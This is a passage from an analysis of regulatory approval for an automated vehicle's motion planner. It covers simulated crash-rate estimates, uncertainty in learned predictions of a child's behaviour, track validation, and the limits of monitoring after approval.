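The uncertainty requirement is more useful. Suppose a conflict occurs once in 1,000 trips, and the planner always keeps going and crashes whenever the child walks into its path. The two models then predict 1 and 40 crashes per 100,000 trips. If the highest acceptable rate is 5, the planner passes under the first model and fails under the second. A cautious authority would reject the planner unless the manufacturer could rule out the higher estimate. But models trained on the same recordings might both put the chance of the child walking into the planner's path at 1%, which would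 make the calculated uncertainty misleadingly small.

The authority could still accept the simulator for other parts of the test. Track measurements can validate the braking distance, and a moving dummy can help validate detection. The regulation's tests include a dummy crossing the lane at 5 km/h. For the child's reaction, the manufacturer could assume that she always walks into the car's path, which would give up to 100 crashes per 100,000 trips. The planner would then fail, and the manufacturer would have to make it slow down near parked vans or brake as soon as the car detects her.

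Under the UN rules, the manufacturer could defend the learned prediction in its safety case and promise to monitor the vehicles after approval. Monitoring might eventually show whether the prediction was right, but only if approved cars kept going in front of real children.
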